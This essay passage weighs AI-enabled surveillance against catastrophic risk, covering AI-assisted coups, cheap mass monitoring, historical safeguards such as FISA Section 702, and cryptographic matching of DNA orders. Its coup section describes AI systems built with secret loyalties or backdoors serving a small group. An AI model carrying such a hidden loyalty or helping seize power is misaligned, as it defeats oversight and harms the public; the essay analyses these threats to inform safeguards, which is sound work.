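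A supplier's refusal is one of the few checks that come from outside the government, though the Pentagon could fairly object that elected officials and courts, rather than a private company, should decide what the military may do. The government's power to blacklist the supplier weakens this check, and Lin's ruling only partly relieved that pressure.

Giving more people access to powerful models would weaken every gatekeeper, but it would also help attackers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can hold decision-makers accountable and contest their decisions.

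### How AI could let a few people seize power

People trying to take over a country have always needed a lot of help. They need soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and either group may refuse. In August 1991, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by replacing the people who might refuse. They describe three dangers:

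- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems before the army or government came to rely on them.
- A small group could keep sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

Making AI more obedient would not solve the problem. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that an entirely obedient system could do enormous damage on the orders of a dictator or a doomsday cult.

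The Forethought argument is a forecast, and nobody has staged the kind of coup it describes. Such a coup would require AI that can do much of the work of an army or a government, and courts, rival companies and other countries would have to fail to stop the plotters in time. Secret loyalties are the hardest of the three dangers to dismiss, because nobody would try to correct a flaw they did not know about.

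If Davidson and colleagues are right, that strengthens the case for targeted monitoring in one respect, because the highly capable people who could cause a catastrophe include the heads of AI companies and governments, and the few engineers who could make a model secretly loyal to them. Records of who changes a model's training data, or of what executives ask an unreleased model to do, could expose a plot early.

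Executives and officials usually control the monitoring. A president with files on the staff of every AI company would find it easier to pressure an engineer into building a backdoor, and to discredit another engineer who reported it. The same records could protect or endanger the public, depending on who reads them. If only the chief executive sees them, they mainly help identify disobedient engineers, whereas an outside inspector could use them to catch the chief executive misusing AI.

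Davidson and colleagues therefore focus on limiting leaders. They recommend rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, independent checks of those systems for secret loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several bodies so that no group has a monopoly.

### What happens when watching becomes cheap

In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of 16 million, or roughly one employee for every 180 people, not counting informers. Few governments could afford surveillance on that scale. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the money and labour that mass surveillance requires, though it does not create authoritarian practices.

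AI could make it affordable for a government to monitor its whole population. Suppose a person's messages, searches and documents come to 10,000 words a day, and an AI model can read a million words for $1. Reading everything would cost about $4 per person per year, or about $18,000 for 5,000 AI researchers and $1.2 billion for all 340 million Americans. The United States spends more than $100 billion a year on intelligence. These figures rest on an assumed price and exclude the cost of collecting the data and acting on it. Even so, cost would no longer do much to stop a government from extending a programme for a few thousand experts to everyone, which would leave the law as the only strong limit.

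The law also has gaps. Scientific American writes that the present legal framework "was built for an era of human review". Amodei notes that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can automatically combine them into a picture of someone's whole life.

Employing fewer people also means fewer can object. An analyst may refuse an improper order or go to a journalist, as Edward Snowden did. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar danger in ordinary administration, where automated systems could make many decisions without an official's judgement.

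Automation could also help control the people who do the monitoring. Garfinkel (2018), an AI governance researcher, points out that people can inspect a program's code, measure its error rate and keep reliable records of what it does, all of which is harder with a human analyst. A program also has no personal motive to look up partners or exes, which NSA staff did often enough to coin a name for it, "LOVEINT". These advantages depend on the agency letting outsiders inspect the program.

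### Which safeguards worked

Requiring outside approval, such as a judge's, before monitoring begins has limited how many people are monitored. The US surveillance court's individual orders now cover far fewer Americans than the FBI's Security Index did. But judges see only what officials give them, and the court approved flawed applications to monitor Carter Page. OpenAI's referrals of users to police and China's exit bans don't require outside approval.

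A narrow purpose has been a weak safeguard on its own. For example, the NSA's Project MINARET expanded to cover antiwar protesters without any new law. Limits have held better when they are tied to something definite. The FBI's checks on biologists, for instance, still cover only people who want access to listed pathogens and toxins.

Notice and appeal have corrected many individual mistakes, including wrongful refusals of access to select agents. People on the Security Index had no chance to appeal, because the list was secret. Investigators working in secret cannot warn a suspect in advance, but they can tell the person afterwards. US criminal wiretap law normally requires notice to the people named in an order within 90 days after the order ends. A similar rule for AI researchers would let innocent people complain, though it would also alert some guilty ones.

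Logs of what monitoring staff do made it possible to find the FBI's improper searches under Section 702. Such logs work only if they cover every way of accessing the data, and the FBI left a gap by using a filtering tool without recording that use.

Expiry dates repeatedly forced Congress to reconsider Section 702, and in 2024 it made 56 changes to the law, by CyberScoop's count. Marquis (2025), in *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*, thought those reforms might be successful enough to win a simple extension, but the law lapsed in June 2026. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on three bills that would have renewed the law with reforms. An expiry date may end a power without ending its effects. Surveillance under Section 702 has continued since the law lapsed, and the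 FBI's list of people to detain likewise remained after the detention law ended. An expiry date would be a stronger limit if the law also required agencies to delete their files.

Divided control works only if the people sharing it cannot remove each other, as when a missile officer cannot dismiss a partner who refuses to turn a key. President Trump, however, was able to dismiss inspectors general and most of the privacy oversight board. Bostrom's proposal to have several independent parties approve the use of a surveillance system would fail in the same way if one leader could replace them all.

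Independent audits have been good at finding abuse, but slow. The reports on Carter Page and COINTELPRO came years after the abuses began. Auditors also need somebody to act on their findings, and the Commerce Department failed to act for years after GAO criticised its checks on export licences.

### Reporting only a defined threat

Most of these safeguards limit what people do with information they have already collected. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Nielsen asks whether better-designed monitoring could prevent abuse from the start. He proposes "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, using mathematical proof where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

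Nielsen is hopeful because he sees obvious improvements to try, though he does not offer a design. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition, and have rarely divided the work among people with different motives. He also observes that Apple knows more about him than the Stasi knew about most citizens, yet technology companies seem to have done surprisingly little harm to individuals. This is only limited reassurance about monitoring by states, which can imprison people, as Apple cannot.

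Garfinkel illustrates the idea with a bomb-sniffing dog. A police officer who opens a bag sees everything in it, whereas a perfectly accurate dog reveals only whether it contains a bomb. Real detectors are less reliable, and their results can reflect the suspicions of the person using them. In a 2011 experiment, Lisa Lit and colleagues told dog handlers that markers showed where drugs or explosives were hidden. Nothing was hidden, but handlers still reported many alerts, especially at the marked spots.

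Cryptography can do something similar with records. Garfinkel describes police looking for someone who robbed three banks. They could collect the records of tens of thousands of phones used nearby, or use a 2014 method that reveals only the numbers of phones used near all three banks.

A related method could help with DNA orders, because an attacker might split an order for a dangerous virus between two companies. Suppose 300 of company A's customers and 200 of company B's have bought fragments of that virus, and two of these customers have bought fragments from both companies.

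1. Both companies use the same public formula to turn each customer's identity into a large number, *x*.
2. Company A chooses a secret number *a* and calculates *x<sup>a</sup>* for each of its customers. Company B chooses *b* and calculates *x<sup>b</sup>*. They use a kind of arithmetic in which it is impractical to work backwards from the result to *x*.
3. The companies exchange their results, and each applies its own secret number to the other's list. Company B returns company A's list in the original order.
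4. A customer on both lists now produces the same result twice, because (*x<sup>a</sup>*)<sup>*b*</sup> = (*x<sup>b</sup>*)<sup>*a*</sup>. Company A can see which two of its customers match.

Investigators would get two names instead of 498. Both customers might be vaccine researchers, so somebody would still have to ask why they placed the orders.

An attacker could avoid a match by using a different name at each company. A dishonest company could also add people to its own list to find out whether they had bought from the other. More importantly, the method works only when someone can define the threat precisely. A list of viral fragments is precise enough, but nobody has a comparable definition of an employee who intends to kill people.

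No one has proved that such a system would resist abuse by the government running it, either. Garfinkel cites work by Joshua Kroll showing that cryptography can often prove that officials followed an approved procedure without revealing its details. That would help against officials who secretly break the rules but wouldn't stop a government from approving worse ones. For example, the method that finds names on two DNA companies' customer lists could just as easily find people who attended two protests.

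Most citizens could not check the cryptography and would have to trust experts who could. Nielsen himself is "extremely uneasy" about how technological solutions shift power to people who understand the technology.

### Weighing catastrophe against lasting tyranny

Suppose a monitoring programme reduces the chance of a catastrophe but makes lasting tyranny slightly more likely. Judged only by expected harm, it is worth having if:

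*prC* > *qT* + *h*

Here *p* is the chance of a catastrophe without the programme, *r* is the share of that chance the programme removes, and *C* is how bad the catastrophe would be. For the programme's harms, *q* is the added chance of lasting tyranny, *T* is how bad that would be, and *h* is the everyday harm from false alarms, lost privacy and scientists who leave the field.

For example, leaving *h* aside, suppose a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance over 20 years and the programme removes a tenth of that risk, or 0.1 percentage points. If the programme adds 0.05 points to the chance of tyranny, it is worth having unless tyranny would be more than twice as bad as the catastrophe. If it adds 0.2 points, it is worth having only if the catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as tyranny. Nobody can estimate these chances precisely enough to tell which case applies.

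Survivors might rebuild after a pandemic that killed 15 per cent of humanity (Bostrom's threshold for devastation), but a regime that used AI to detect all opposition might never fall. Human extinction would also be permanent, so someone who mainly fears extinction may accept risks to liberty that someone who fears a terrible but survivable attack would reject. This uncertainty favours reversible measures. A legislature can repeal background checks for a few hundred employees much more easily than citizens can dismantle a system that a hostile government uses to read their messages.

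Safeguards affect both sides of the calculation. Requiring a judge's approval should reduce *q*, but it may also reduce *r* if investigators have to wait. Publishing the rules lets outsiders check whether they are fair, but it also helps attackers avoid detection.

People who agree on the history can still disagree about *p*. Nielsen calls instructions that are simple and cheap to follow, and that would let a small group cause a catastrophe, "recipes for ruin". He suspects that whether people believe such recipes exist depends largely on their training. Physicists know how surprising a nuclear chain reaction once seemed, while economists have less sense of what might still be discovered about the physical world. Evidence may not settle the question, because anyone who found a recipe would have good reason not to publish it.

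People's estimates of *q* depend on whom they expect to be in charge, as some Democrats showed when they changed their minds about Section 702. People also differ in what they compare monitoring with. MIRI compares its treaty with a world where a few companies build superintelligence, while a civil liberties group is more likely to compare it with the freedoms researchers have now.

Some people reject the calculation itself. Somebody who believes that the state must never knowingly imprison an innocent person would refuse Bostrom's scenario of jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, even if they accepted the estimate of how many lives it would save. Given the same estimate, somebody who counts only expected deaths might accept the scenario.
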